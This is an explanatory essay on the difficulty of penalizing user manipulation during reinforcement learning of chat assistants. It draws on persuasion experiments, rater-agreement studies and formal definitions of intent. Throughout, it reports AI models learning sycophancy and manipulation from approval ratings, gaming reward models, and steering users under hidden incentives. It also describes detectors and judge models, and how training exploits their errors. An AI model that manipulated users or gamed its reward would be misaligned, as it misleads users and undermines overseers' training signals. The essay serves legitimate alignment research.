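# Why manipulation of users is hard to define as a training penalty for AI models

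## What a training penalty on manipulation has to do

Developers train AI chat assistants partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. A training penalty is an amount the developer subtracts from the reward when a response has some unwanted feature. To penalize manipulation of the user, the developer needs a manipulation score for every response during training, and that score has to roughly match what people mean by "manipulation".

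People disagree about what manipulation means. As a working definition, it is influence that is objectionable because of how or why it works, where influence is any change a response makes to what a user believes, wants, feels or does. Most influence is harmless, and much of it is the reason people use an assistant, so a penalty has to pick out the objectionable part.

### How reward shapes a model

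OpenAI, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives a plain account of the training loop. The company presents the model with a prompt, asks it for responses, rates them, and updates the model so that higher-rated responses become more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. Where a question has a checkable answer, a program can do the rating. Advice and conversation have no such check, so developers often train a second model, a preference reward model, to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, set out the standard form. The reward model gives each response a number r, and its own training fits those numbers to human choices so that

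P(person prefers a to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%.

Under one common update rule, the model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training then raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one.

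The training update depends only on the reward, so it equally reinforces a response that won approval by being right and one that won the same approval by making the reader feel clever. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, conclude that a system trained on human approval, without constraints on its behaviour, probably has an incentive to obtain that approval by any means, including manipulation. They mention the authoritative tone of many language models as a possible example, since it may persuade raters to approve wrong answers. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, make the general point that maximizing a reward signal gives a system reason to influence whatever produces the signal. The system doesn't need to plan this. If some sampled responses happen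 to play down bad news and people rate those higher, training makes such responses more common.

An incentive to manipulate users does not always lead a system to manipulate them. Carroll and colleagues note that a system may fail to exploit the incentive because of limited data or insufficient training, and that a system whose outputs barely affect people has little reward to gain by influencing them.

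The incentive to manipulate is stronger when the ratings come from users. Williams and colleagues point out that a model ordinarily has no information about the paid rater who will score it, so it can learn only what works on raters on average. But users have often said a lot about themselves by the time they press thumbs up, and in experiments with simulated users, models learned to exploit this.

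A mild commercial version of the problem occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model more sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses. Before the release, automated tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. This suggests that users may not report the problem themselves, since their approval was part of what had gone wrong.

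### Subtracting a manipulation score

Write R for the original reward. The penalized reward is

R' = R − λM,

where M is the score that a detector gives the response for manipulation and λ (lambda) is a positive weight that the developer chooses. The detector may be a group of human raters, a classifier, or a judge model, which is a language model prompted to score another model's responses.

Baldo and colleagues used a version of this formula to penalize bad habits in general, not manipulation specifically. They trained a language model for two tasks, replying to counselling patients and writing short stories. R was the score from a preference reward model. A judge model checked every response against a list of unwanted habits, and each habit it found lowered the response's score by 0.5 points. One habit was opening a reply with "Okay". When training used the reward model alone, the share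 of counselling replies that opened this way rose from almost zero to about 60%.

Suppose a model writes four responses to one prompt, with rewards of 2, 3, 4 and 7, and the last is manipulative. The average is 4, so the manipulative response has an advantage of +3 and training favours it. If the detector gives it M = 1 and the others M = 0, setting λ = 2 lowers its reward to 5 and the average to 3.5. Its advantage is still +1.5, so the model still learns to manipulate, but more slowly. At λ = 4 its advantage is zero, and at λ = 6 it is −1.5. How large λ must be therefore depends on how much approval the manipulation earns, which varies from prompt to prompt.

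A developer can use a detector in three ways. The first is to subtract a penalty from the reward. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) distinguishes a penalty proportional to the detector's score from a fixed penalty that applies once the score passes a threshold. The paper also defines the second use, screening, in which the developer discards flagged responses. In the invented case, discarding the fourth response means that the model learns only from comparing the other three, with rewards of 2, 3 and 4, and is trained neither towards nor away from the manipulative one. The third use is to train on flagged responses as negative examples, which makes them less likely however much the user liked them. Williams and colleagues tried screening and negative examples on data with thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels.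 In most of their set-ups they removed from the training data any conversation that the judge model vetoed, and in one they added it to the negative examples.

The choice matters a lot when the detector wrongly flags an honest response. Discarding the response wastes it, but subtracting from its reward or training against it teaches the model to avoid honest responses of that kind.

The nearest thing to a production precedent is again OpenAI's. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI scored model responses for sycophancy, using conversations representative of real use, and used the scores as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test prompts, the sycophancy score was 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for its replacement, gpt-5-main. In early tests on live traffic, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paid users. These are OpenAI's own measurements,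 and the two models differ in other ways, so the whole drop cannot be attributed to this training signal. The results do suggest that a penalty can reduce a behaviour related to manipulation. But sycophancy is a narrower target. Much of it is unmerited praise or agreement, which a judge can often see in the exchange. The same document describes emotional dependency as particularly hard to measure, partly because it currently seems rare.

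### What the score has to measure, and keep measuring

M has to meet the same two requirements in all three uses. First, it has to be computable from the information available during training, which includes the prompt, the response, the rest of the conversation, any rating the user gave and, for a developer's own model, the activity inside the network. That information doesn't include what the user believed beforehand, what they would have decided after a different answer, or whether they are glad of the decision six months later. Second, M has to take little time and compute to calculate. Baldo and colleagues trained for 200 steps with 512 responses at each, so their judge model had to check about 100,000 responses in a single run, far more than a team of careful human readers could manage.

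M also has to separate manipulation from legitimate influence, and keep doing so while training pushes the model towards whatever raises R'. Many scores that look good on a test set fail this second requirement. A detector may judge nearly all of the model's current responses correctly by relying on a surface feature, but that feature may no longer be a reliable sign of manipulation once training changes the responses.

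Preference reward models show how much this can matter, since developers have optimized against them for years. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small language models against such reward models and used two stronger reward models as the standard of true quality. By the end, 41% to 66% of the gain in reward did not show up in the stronger models' scores. The language models learned different behaviours depending on the reward model's particular errors. One reward model favoured responses that looked diligent, whether or not they contained an answer. Before training against it, the two language models tested left 10% and 21% of ordinary factual questions unanswered. Afterwards they left 67% and 98% unanswered, typically explaining how the user could look the answer up instead.

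True quality in those runs mostly stopped improving rather than collapsing. In Baldo and colleagues' study, however, the model trained on the reward model alone peaked at 3.69 on an outside benchmark of counselling quality and finished at 3.37, while its reward kept rising. Neither study measured manipulation. But M is part of the quantity that training increases, so training can exploit its mistakes just as it can exploit those of a reward model. If M misses a form of manipulation that users like, that form keeps its full reward. A developer also can't rule this out by testing the detector first. Wong and colleagues, working on other unwanted behaviours, found that a detector's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it worked during training.

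### Why M cannot simply measure influence

Some researchers have proposed treating all intentional influence on people as manipulative, whether or not it does harm. A penalty could then be defined without anyone having to decide which changes in a person are good. Carroll and colleagues reply that almost any AI system in contact with people will influence them, and that many systems are valuable because they do. Their example is a system that chooses the order of a student's maths exercises so as to change what the student believes.

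Most of what a chat assistant does well also changes what users believe, feel or do. An explanation of why the seasons change replaces a wrong belief with a right one. Advice to have a doctor look at a mole changes what someone does that week. A user who learns that their program has a security hole will probably be better informed and more worried, and encouragement before an exam is meant to change how someone feels. If the penalty were based on the size of the change, it would be greatest where the user had been most mistaken, and the model could avoid it by writing answers that have no effect on anyone. Users also ask to be influenced, for instance when they want help to study more, and it is hard to see what a developer would gain by penalizing a model for doing what they asked.

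If M measured false statements instead, it would catch some manipulation but miss a large part of it. Carroll and colleagues observe that a person who does not want a friend to board a plane can tell them about real recent crashes. Framing raises the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* describes a surgeon who can tell a patient that an operation has a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate. Both are accurate, but some evidence suggests that patients choose the operation more often when they hear the survival rate, and a surgeon who gives both figures still has to put one first.

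Philosophers define manipulation in roughly three ways: as influence that bypasses a person's reason, tricks them, or pressures them. None of these accounts is generally accepted, and there is no consensus even on which nudges (small changes in how someone presents a choice) are manipulative. A developer therefore has no settled definition to turn into code.

Suppose two companies run assistants, and a user of each asks whether to cancel a subscription. Both assistants give the same reply, word for word: cancelling would delete the user's saved history, and the price has gone up for new customers, so coming back later would cost more. Both statements are true, and a sensible friend might mention them. The first company's training rewarded answers that helped users decide well, and its assistant gives these facts because they bear on the decision. The second company's training rewarded retention,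 and its assistant gives them because such replies kept people paying. Many people would call the second assistant's reply manipulative, or at least suspect, but would have no complaint about the first. A detector that sees only the question and the answer has to give both replies the same score. A high score would discourage relevant advice at the first company, while a low score would leave the second company's assistant unpenalized.

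Carroll and colleagues describe notions of manipulation along four dimensions, without claiming that these add up to a definition. The system has an incentive if influencing the user would have raised its reward in training. It has intent, on their account, if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective, though rival definitions differ considerably. Covertness is the degree to which the user is unaware of how the system is trying to influence them. Harm, on one version they discuss, means that the user would have been better off without the system's action, and any such judgement depends on disputed values about what is good for people. In the subscription case, anyone who can inspect the second company's reward function can see the incentive, but the incentive alone does not prove that it caused the reply. Intent depends on how the assistant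 arrived at the reply. Covertness depends on whether the user realizes that a reward for retention lies behind the choice of facts, and harm on whether they would have been better off cancelling.

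## Judging manipulation from the text of a response

The simplest detector checks the conversation for a textual feature that people associate with manipulation. A judge model can do this quickly, using only what the developer has during training. The subscription example shows that no such detector can be right every time. But a developer might accept some errors, so it matters which errors each textual criterion produces and how common they are likely to be.

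### False statements

Falsehood is an attractive criterion because a fact-checker can apply it without a theory of manipulation, but it also covers answers that nobody would call manipulative. For example, an assistant might give last year's opening hours for a museum, causing the user to make a wasted trip. Penalizing such answers would push the model towards accuracy, which is welcome, but the developer presumably rewards accuracy already.

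The criterion also misses true statements chosen to mislead, as with the plane crashes. A developer could tell the judge model to look for omissions as well, but every answer leaves out almost everything that is true, so the judge would have to distinguish misleading omissions from harmless ones. Suppose a user asks whether to buy an extended warranty for a washing machine. The assistant gives the correct repair costs for three common breakdowns but doesn't mention that the manufacturer's guarantee covers all three for the next five years. The judge can identify this omission as misleading only if it has information about the guarantee, which may not be in the prompt.

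### Emotional appeals and lists of cues

Penalizing emotional language would discourage some honest answers and miss some manipulative ones, even though many people would say that manipulation works on the emotions. For example, a user with diabetes might ask whether it matters if they stop checking their feet. An honest answer mentions ulcers, infection and amputation, and it will probably frighten them, but the fear is warranted. A model that loses reward for causing it would learn to give a vaguer warning. The same penalty would not catch an assistant that calmly compares three broadband packages in a table but leaves out the cheapest one available in order to sell a more expensive one.

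Some evidence suggests that emotional tone is a poor guide to whether text is manipulative. In *MentalManip*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) collected 4,000 dialogues from film scripts and had people label each one as manipulative or not. They then used a classifier to assign each dialogue a dominant emotion. The mix of emotions was similar in both groups, with joy and anger the most common in each. One emotion per dialogue is a coarse measure, and the dialogues are between film characters rather than with chat assistants. But Carroll and colleagues describe a related problem with a published definition of manipulation. Its proposers accept that it could count a story that plays on the emotions as harmful.

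A list of manipulative cues is more specific. These cues are recognizable features of text, such as false urgency or an appeal to guilt, that count as signs of manipulation. Google DeepMind used a list of eight in trials with human participants. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) lists 17 tactics with an example of each. Its example of an appeal to authority cites leading researchers at Harvard, and its example of gaslighting is "Are you sure that's really what you want?" Both lines can be manipulative, but they also appear in good advice, since a careful adviser cites experts and checks that people mean what they ask for.

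Some cues also depend on facts the judge may be unable to check. A warning that an offer ends tonight is useful information if it is true, but false urgency if the assistant made it up.

Consent also makes manipulation harder to judge. Suppose a user is training for a half-marathon and asks the assistant to be a tough coach. The assistant points out that the race is six weeks away, predicts that the user will be angry with themselves on the start line if they skip today's run, and orders them to put their shoes on. A cue detector would find urgency, anticipated regret and pressure, all of which the user requested. A judge that reads the whole conversation can allow for the request, but it still has to decide how far the permission extends, since it probably does not cover mocking the user's weight, for example.

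Making the list longer can create new errors. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) had a judge model score conversations from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulation strategies. One of these, "strategic sandbagging", is presenting oneself as neutral while steering the user. When the researchers instructed one of the tested models, DeepSeek-V3.2, to be objective and complete and to respect the user's autonomy, its average scores for fostering dependency and for emotional blackmail fell by 1.41 and 1.03 points, but its score for strategic sandbagging rose. Across all the tested models, higher sandbagging scores also went with simulated users who were better at keeping their own view (a correlation of 0.34). The researchers suggest that the rise may reflect more cautious wording rather than clearly harmful manipulation. If so, a penalty on the total score would have penalized the model for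 some of the balance it was told to show.

### Strong influence without a suspicious cue

The largest study of persuasion by chatbots suggests that cue lists are of limited use, because the most effective influence doesn't usually carry a cue. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model for two to ten turns, and rated the statement again. In the treatment group, the researchers prompted the model to argue for a set position using one of eight randomly assigned strategies. They measured persuasion as the difference in average final agreement between this group and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

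A basic prompt that told the model only to be as persuasive as it could moved opinion by 8.34 percentage points. The most effective of the eight prompts told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence, and it moved opinion by 10.60 points, or 27% more. Moral reframing and deep canvassing sound more like psychological influence, but both did worse than the basic prompt. Moral reframing recasts an argument in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing draws on the listener's experiences. Giving the models personal information about the participant added only 0.43 points on average.

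Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. Strategies that produced more claims tended to persuade more, with an average correlation of 0.76. Correlations run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The 95% interval was very wide, from 0.05 to 0.99, so the strength of the relationship is uncertain. The researchers estimated the slope more precisely, at 0.30 points of persuasion per additional claim (interval 0.23 to 0.38). However, they randomized the prompts, not the number of claims, so other differences in the writing may explain part of the effect.

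*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with newer models, supports the same conclusion. It compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders, including elite competitive debaters. The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human message lengths and typing speeds, they made about 12, and their advantage over specially coached debaters disappeared. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The models also used fewer intensifying words than the human persuaders, so a detector that looked for overconfident language might have flagged the less persuasive side more often.

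None of this shows that the models in either study manipulated anyone. A good answer to a political question would also be full of relevant facts. This makes it hard for a developer to choose what to penalize. A penalty on cues would not affect the most effective method of persuasion, and a penalty on the density of information would make the assistant less informative.

The 2025 study's accuracy results appear to support the falsehood criterion, because accuracy was lower where persuasion was higher. A model with web search rated 466,769 claims and judged 81% of them accurate. On a subset, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. When prompted to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under the other prompts. The researchers also trained a reward model to predict changes in belief and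 used it to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies. Among the open-source models they tested this on, persuasion rose by 2.32 points and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 points.

But falsehood does not appear to be what made the responses persuasive. When the researchers told Llama-3.1-405B to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 points, but its persuasiveness did not rise significantly (the estimate was a fall of 0.73 points). This is a weak test, since the instruction changed accuracy so little. Across all conditions, they also found no evidence that inaccurate claims were associated with more persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. Inaccuracy seems more like a by-product of making many claims. Penalizing false statements would be worthwhile for its own sake, but it would probably leave most of the persuasive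 effect in place.

### Covertness

Another option, raised by the subscription case, is to penalize influence that the user does not notice. Covertness matters, according to Carroll and colleagues, because people who are unaware of an attempt to influence them cannot consent to it and may fail to resist it. But much ordinary tact is covert. Suppose an assistant can tell that a user is upset, so it puts the reassuring part of a test result first and keeps its sentences short. The user feels calmer without knowing why. They would be unlikely to object on finding out, and it would be tiresome if the assistant announced each such choice.

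Open pressure causes the opposite error. A companion chatbot might tell a user that it will be lonely if they log off, and add that it is saying this to make them stay. It has not hidden its aim, but some users would stay out of guilt, and many people would call the message manipulative.

Covertness also depends on what the reader realizes, which the text doesn't show. The developer could ask users, but Carroll and colleagues warn that people may be wrong about how a system works, and that asking whether it tried to change them may prompt them to say yes. They consider treating behavior as covert if users don't understand the system. By that measure, almost everything a language model writes would be covert, since few users know how it produces its answers.

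The 2026 persuasion experiments suggest that users may be poor at noticing inaccurate claims. After each conversation, participants rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up". Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between these ratings and the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Participants' sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Selective emphasis is presumably harder to notice than a false claim, so users' reports are unlikely to reveal it.

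### Harmful content

A manipulation penalty could reuse developers' existing classifiers for harmful content, but these may flag responses that aren't manipulative. Suppose a user asks for the best case for putting all their savings into one company's shares. The assistant gives it, calls it one-sided, and explains that they could lose everything. Following the advice could do serious damage, so a harm classifier might well flag the response, even though it doesn't mislead the user.

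A harm classifier would also miss a lot of manipulation. For example, a lonely user might ask an assistant every Friday what to do at the weekend. The assistant, whose training rewarded time spent in the app, recommends a film each week and offers to talk about it afterwards. No single reply is harmful. Any harm comes from what the replies displace over several months, such as evenings with friends, so a classifier that scores one response at a time can't detect it.

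Some influence that bypasses deliberation may do good. Carroll and colleagues give organ donation as an example. Registrations rise greatly when people are donors by default and have to opt out, partly because changing a default takes effort. Some may call this a beneficial nudge, while others may object that it overrides people's own judgement. A developer who penalizes only harmful manipulation takes a side in that dispute.

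### How well raters agree

Since each individual criterion has obvious exceptions, a developer might instead ask raters for an overall judgement of whole conversations, then train a judge model on their labels. People seem to recognize manipulation in many cases even though they could not define it. The approach works only if raters agree reasonably well with one another and the judge model's labels agree with theirs.

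In the film study, Wang and colleagues recruited 17 college students and assigned three to each dialogue, with a yes-or-no question about manipulation. All three gave the same answer for 2,915 of the 4,000 dialogues. The raw rate of agreement is misleading, though, because people who answered at random would sometimes agree. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

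Kappa is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. The published counts imply that two annotators of the same dialogue agreed about 82% of the time and that roughly 66% of all answers were "yes". By chance, two raters would give the same answer in about 0.66² + 0.34² = 0.55 of cases. Kappa is therefore about (0.82 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) = 0.60, which matches the reported 0.596 and is conventionally considered moderate agreement.

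Annotators agreed less in another study of human conversation. *SELF-PERCEPT* (Khanna, Seth and colleagues, 2025) used 220 dialogues from transcripts of the reality show *Survivor*, whose contestants have good reason to manipulate each other. Five annotators labelled every dialogue, and their kappa was 0.429. These group conversations may be harder to judge than the two-person film scenes.

There is less evidence on how well human raters agree about conversations between people and a chat assistant. Shen and colleagues had two trained annotators rate manipulation from 1 to 5. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, was 0.61. Alpha can treat a 3 and a 4 as closer than a 1 and a 5. The figure comes from only 17 conversations, so a few different ratings could have changed it a lot. The two annotators gave exactly the same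 score to 6 of the 17.

*CogManip* has far more data and compares human scores with a judge model's. Yue and colleagues tested 13 models in 1,000 scenarios, with another language model playing the user. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, and 14 trained annotators separately scored 1,680 of the resulting dialogues on the 15 strategies, for a maximum total of 150. The annotators used the scale very differently. Some gave totals from 0 to 120, while most of the judge's fell between 20 and 40. The researchers therefore shifted and rescaled each annotator's scores to have the same average and spread. Human and judge scores then correlated at 0.459.

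A straight-line relationship between the two scores accounts for about 21% of the variation in either one (0.459 squared). The researchers cite a p-value of about 10⁻⁸⁸ as strong evidence that the judge is reliable. That rules out a correlation of zero, but with 1,680 dialogues even a weak relationship would be statistically significant. A penalty needs a judge that ranks individual responses correctly, and a judge with a correlation of 0.459 could still make many mistakes.

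The judge also read the strategy behind each reply, which a detector working only from the text of the reply could not do. The tested models had a hidden goal in their instructions and wrote out their strategy before replying. The judge was instructed to count even "one extra empathetic sentence" if the model had planned it as part of a strategy, which is partly a test of intent. From the reply alone, the judge could not have told a planned kind sentence from an ordinary one.

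### Poor instructions or a contested concept

The developer can write better instructions if raters disagree because the current ones are vague, but this will help less if the raters disagree about what manipulation is.

Some of the disagreement clearly comes from the instructions annotators were given. Annotators in *CogManip* used the scale in very different ways, which looks like a failure of calibration that shared examples of a 2, a 5 and an 8 might have reduced. But Khanna and colleagues gave their annotators training sessions, worked examples and a manual defining each technique, and still obtained the lowest kappa of the studies here. Their annotators found persuasion, anger and shaming fairly easy to label but had trouble with accusation, denial and feigned innocence.

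Those three are probably hard to judge because the text lacks the necessary information. Someone who denies breaking a promise may be lying or telling the truth, and feigned innocence is meant to look like real innocence. Two annotators who share a definition of manipulation could still disagree because they guess differently about what the speaker knows, and rewriting the manual wouldn't tell them which guess is right.

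In a small study by Shen and colleagues, the same two people rated the same 17 conversations on different questions. When they rated how far the assistant was pursuing a hidden incentive, such as keeping the user dependent on it, alpha was 0.80 and they gave identical scores to 13 conversations. When they rated manipulation, alpha was 0.61 and they gave identical scores to 6. When they labelled tactics in 98 individual turns, alpha was 0.47. The annotators could evidently agree when the question was concrete enough, which suggests that part of the disagreement comes from the word "manipulation". Wang and colleagues also call the judgement very subjective. However, 17 conversations are too few to be confident about the gap.

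All of these causes probably contribute, and the raters' instructions are probably the easiest to fix. But a developer can get nearly perfect agreement by telling raters to mark any response that mentions a deadline. High agreement shows that people can apply a rule consistently, and the developer still needs some other reason to think that the rule identifies manipulation.

### Ratings and changes in belief

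The main experiment in *The Hidden Puppet Master* makes it possible to check the ratings against what happens to users. In it, 1,035 people in the US and UK asked GPT-4o for everyday advice on topics such as investing or loneliness. In some conditions, the researchers gave the model a hidden incentive that was either harmful or beneficial to the user. Participants rated their belief in a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

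Shen and colleagues then scored every conversation with nine measures from earlier work on detecting manipulation and persuasion. Eight had essentially no correlation with how much beliefs changed (−0.05 to 0.04), and the ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.14. The researchers note that this does not make the detectors bad at their intended job, since recognizing manipulative language is a different task from predicting its effect. But a penalty using these scores could punish a clumsy guilt trip that the user ignores more than smooth steering that changes the user's beliefs.

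The researchers also asked four language models to predict each participant's final rating from the conversation and the initial rating. The predicted changes correlated with the actual ones at 0.38 to 0.46, much better than the detectors did. Telling the models about the participant's background and personality made no consistent difference. The errors were still large, typically 20 to 22 points on the 100-point scale. Actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so a model that always guessed the average change would have done only slightly worse. Some of the correlation may also come from the initial rating, because a person who starts at 95 has little room to move up. Even a perfect predictor would measure only influence, and developers would still have to decide which kinds of influence to penalize.

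### When manipulation is rare

Even a detector that agrees well with careful raters can give mostly wrong penalties if manipulation is uncommon. For example, if 100 of 10,000 responses are manipulative, a detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 benign ones will penalize 80 manipulative responses and 495 benign ones. About 86% of its penalties would be wrong.

The same detector would look excellent on a balanced test set. With 100 manipulative and 100 benign responses, it would flag 80 of the manipulative ones and 5 of the benign ones, so 94% of its flags would be right. Khanna and colleagues' dataset is balanced like this. About 70% of the film dialogues count as manipulative by majority vote, because the researchers had filtered the scripts for likely cases. Figures from such sets are a poor guide to how a penalty would behave on ordinary traffic.

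*MentalManip* provides a real example. Before choosing dialogues to annotate, Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4 over a large collection of film dialogue and examined 1,378 dialogues that it had flagged as manipulative. They confirmed 464, so the other 914, or 66%, were false alarms. A current model would probably do better than GPT-4, but the arithmetic applies to any detector.

In the invented example, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.8% for half the penalties to be correct. If manipulation were ten times rarer, the rate would have to fall to about 0.08%. Rates this low would be hard to verify with existing labels. The three annotators split on 27% of the film dialogues. Ordinary assistant replies should be easier to classify, but a developer cannot measure an error rate of 0.8% against labels that are wrong or disputed more often than that.

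How much harm the 495 mistaken penalties do depends on which answers receive them. If the mistakes are random, they mostly add noise and slow training. But a detector built on textual cues will probably flag the same kinds of answers repeatedly, such as frightening health warnings, pep talks and mentions of genuine deadlines, and training will make those answers less common.

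## Specifying and measuring intent

The two subscription assistants gave the same reply for different reasons, and many people would call that a difference in intent. A penalty that accounted for intent could lower the retention-trained assistant's reward without penalizing the advice-trained one, which was rewarded for helping users decide well.

To penalize intentional manipulation, a developer needs to define intent for a language model and find a way to measure it. Carroll and colleagues found no consensus on how to measure intent in AI systems, or on how much of it should count. People judge one another's intentions fairly well because they share so much experience, and that skill may not carry over to a system built so differently.

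### Foresight and choice

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, starts from criminal law. On this account, a system directly intends a result when it meets four conditions:

1. It could have acted differently.
2. It can observe or infer whether the result occurs.
3. By its own estimate, its action can cause the result.
4. It aims at the result. The aim may be explicit, or it may be implicit, which means that the system had an alternative it expected to be less likely to cause the result.

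The result doesn't have to be likely, and it doesn't have to happen.

The retention-trained assistant plausibly meets all four conditions for intending the user to stay. It could have given bare instructions for cancelling, which would have kept fewer people. But the advice-trained assistant also meets the conditions. Any capable language model can predict that some people will stay once they hear what they would lose, and it too could have given bare instructions. Under Ashton's definition, both therefore have the same intent.

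The implicit aim is the difficult part. Ashton defends it as a description of how courts infer intent when they cannot observe it directly. For example, someone who points a loaded gun at another person and fires can hardly deny intending harm. That inference is safe because people rarely have an innocent reason to shoot at someone, but an assistant has an obvious innocent reason to mention that cancelling deletes data.

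Ashton also defines oblique intent, which covers side effects that the system regards as almost certain. The standard example is a person who bombs a plane to collect the insurance but does not want to kill the passengers. Ashton's *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) points out that, without this addition, a narrow definition can classify unacceptable outcomes as unintended side effects. For example, an assistant that keeps users talking late into the night may not aim to deprive them of sleep, but a developer would probably want to penalize it if they were almost certain to lose sleep as a result.

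### The reason for a choice

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, ask whether the agent would still have acted this way if the action had made no difference to the outcome. Their definitions need the agent's beliefs about what causes what, a utility function (numbers that express how much the agent prefers each outcome), and a reference set of alternative actions.

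They count an action as intended if the agent performed it, had at least one alternative, and expected no alternative to give higher utility. The agent intends to affect an outcome if that outcome belongs to a set with two properties:

- Suppose the outcomes in the set are held at the values that the chosen action would give them. Some alternative in the reference set is then at least as good for the agent as the chosen action.
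- No smaller set of outcomes has this effect.

An agent intends a particular result, such as the user staying, only if it also considers that result possible and expects no other possible result to be better.

Suppose the retention-trained assistant gets a utility of 1 if the user stays and 0 if they leave. If 60% of users stay after the warning about history and price, and 30% stay after bare instructions, the warning has an expected utility of 0.6 and the instructions 0.3, so the assistant gives the warning. Now suppose each user would act as if they had received the warning, whichever reply they got. The instructions would then also have an expected utility of 0.6, and the assistant would have no reason to prefer the warning. The assistant therefore intends the warning to affect retention.

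Suppose the advice-trained assistant gets its utility from the user knowing the consequences of cancelling. Holding retention fixed doesn't change its reply, because a user who gets only instructions still won't know about the history. Retention therefore counts as a side effect of the reply, which is the result most people would want.

However, whether the assistant counts as intending to affect retention depends on the reference set. If the alternative is a discount offer that also keeps 60% of users, retention can't explain why the retention-trained assistant chose the warning, so it no longer counts as intending to affect retention. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show the same effect with a man who chooses a job that will impress his girlfriend. He intends to earn $1,000 if the alternative is unemployment, but not if it is another job with the same pay. They accept that intention depends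 on the chosen model and that people may disagree about which model is right. A developer would need a principled way to pick the comparison reply, because the choice can reverse the result.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refine this account. Their starting point is that an agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good for it once that action was guaranteed to cause the outcome too. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and she would stop if they were certain to grow anyway. The full definition has three conditions:

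1. The outcome belongs to a set of outcomes Y, and the present situation belongs to a set of situations W in which the agent's behaviour causes them.
2. If the outcomes in Y were guaranteed in the situations in W, some alternative behaviour would be at least as good for the agent.
3. No smaller choice of Y or W would make the alternative as good.

In symbols, if π is the agent's actual behaviour, π′ the alternative and U the utility, the second condition is

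E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y held in W at its values under π],

where E means the expected value.

The sets of situations correct a fault in the earlier definition, which could count an outcome as intended even when the agent had no influence over it. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender system that is rewarded for watch time. If a user falls asleep with the app running, the system gets its reward but did not intend that viewing. Likewise, the retention-trained assistant intends to keep only the users whom its warning sways. If two users receive the same warning and one of them would have stayed anyway, the assistant intends to keep only the other. A score for a single reply would therefore have to depend on which kind of user was reading it.

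Awkwardly, the definition can also imply that the advice-trained assistant intends some users to stay. Suppose its reward depends on the decision itself, so that it gains when users make the choice that suits them. The warning then earns reward by persuading some users to stay when staying suits them. If those users were guaranteed to stay, instructions without the warning would earn just as much reward, so by the definition the assistant intends them to stay. That seems a fair description and not a sinister one, since a doctor may also intend a patient to keep taking a medicine. But it means that intending to change someone's decision cannot be what makes influence manipulative. The difference is that the advice-trained assistant intends users to stay only when staying is good for them, while the other assistant intends to keep any user it can.

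### A test that uses only behaviour

These definitions refer to the agent's own beliefs and preferences. Carroll and colleagues note that language models hold these implicitly, if at all, and that outsiders cannot easily access them. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioural version, in which an observer fixes the outcome and checks whether the system acts differently. If it does, the outcome was part of its reason for acting. They prove that, for an ideal agent, this version agrees with their main definition. An ideal agent responds optimally to every such change and keeps to its original behaviour only while that is strictly better than the alternative.

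Researchers tried the test on GPT-4. A user who thought they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and the model told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, the model recommended the aspirin. This change is evidence that it had intended its first answer to make the user seek help. In another trial, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana". It gave hints, stopped once the user had mentioned a banana, and continued when the user mentioned an apple instead.

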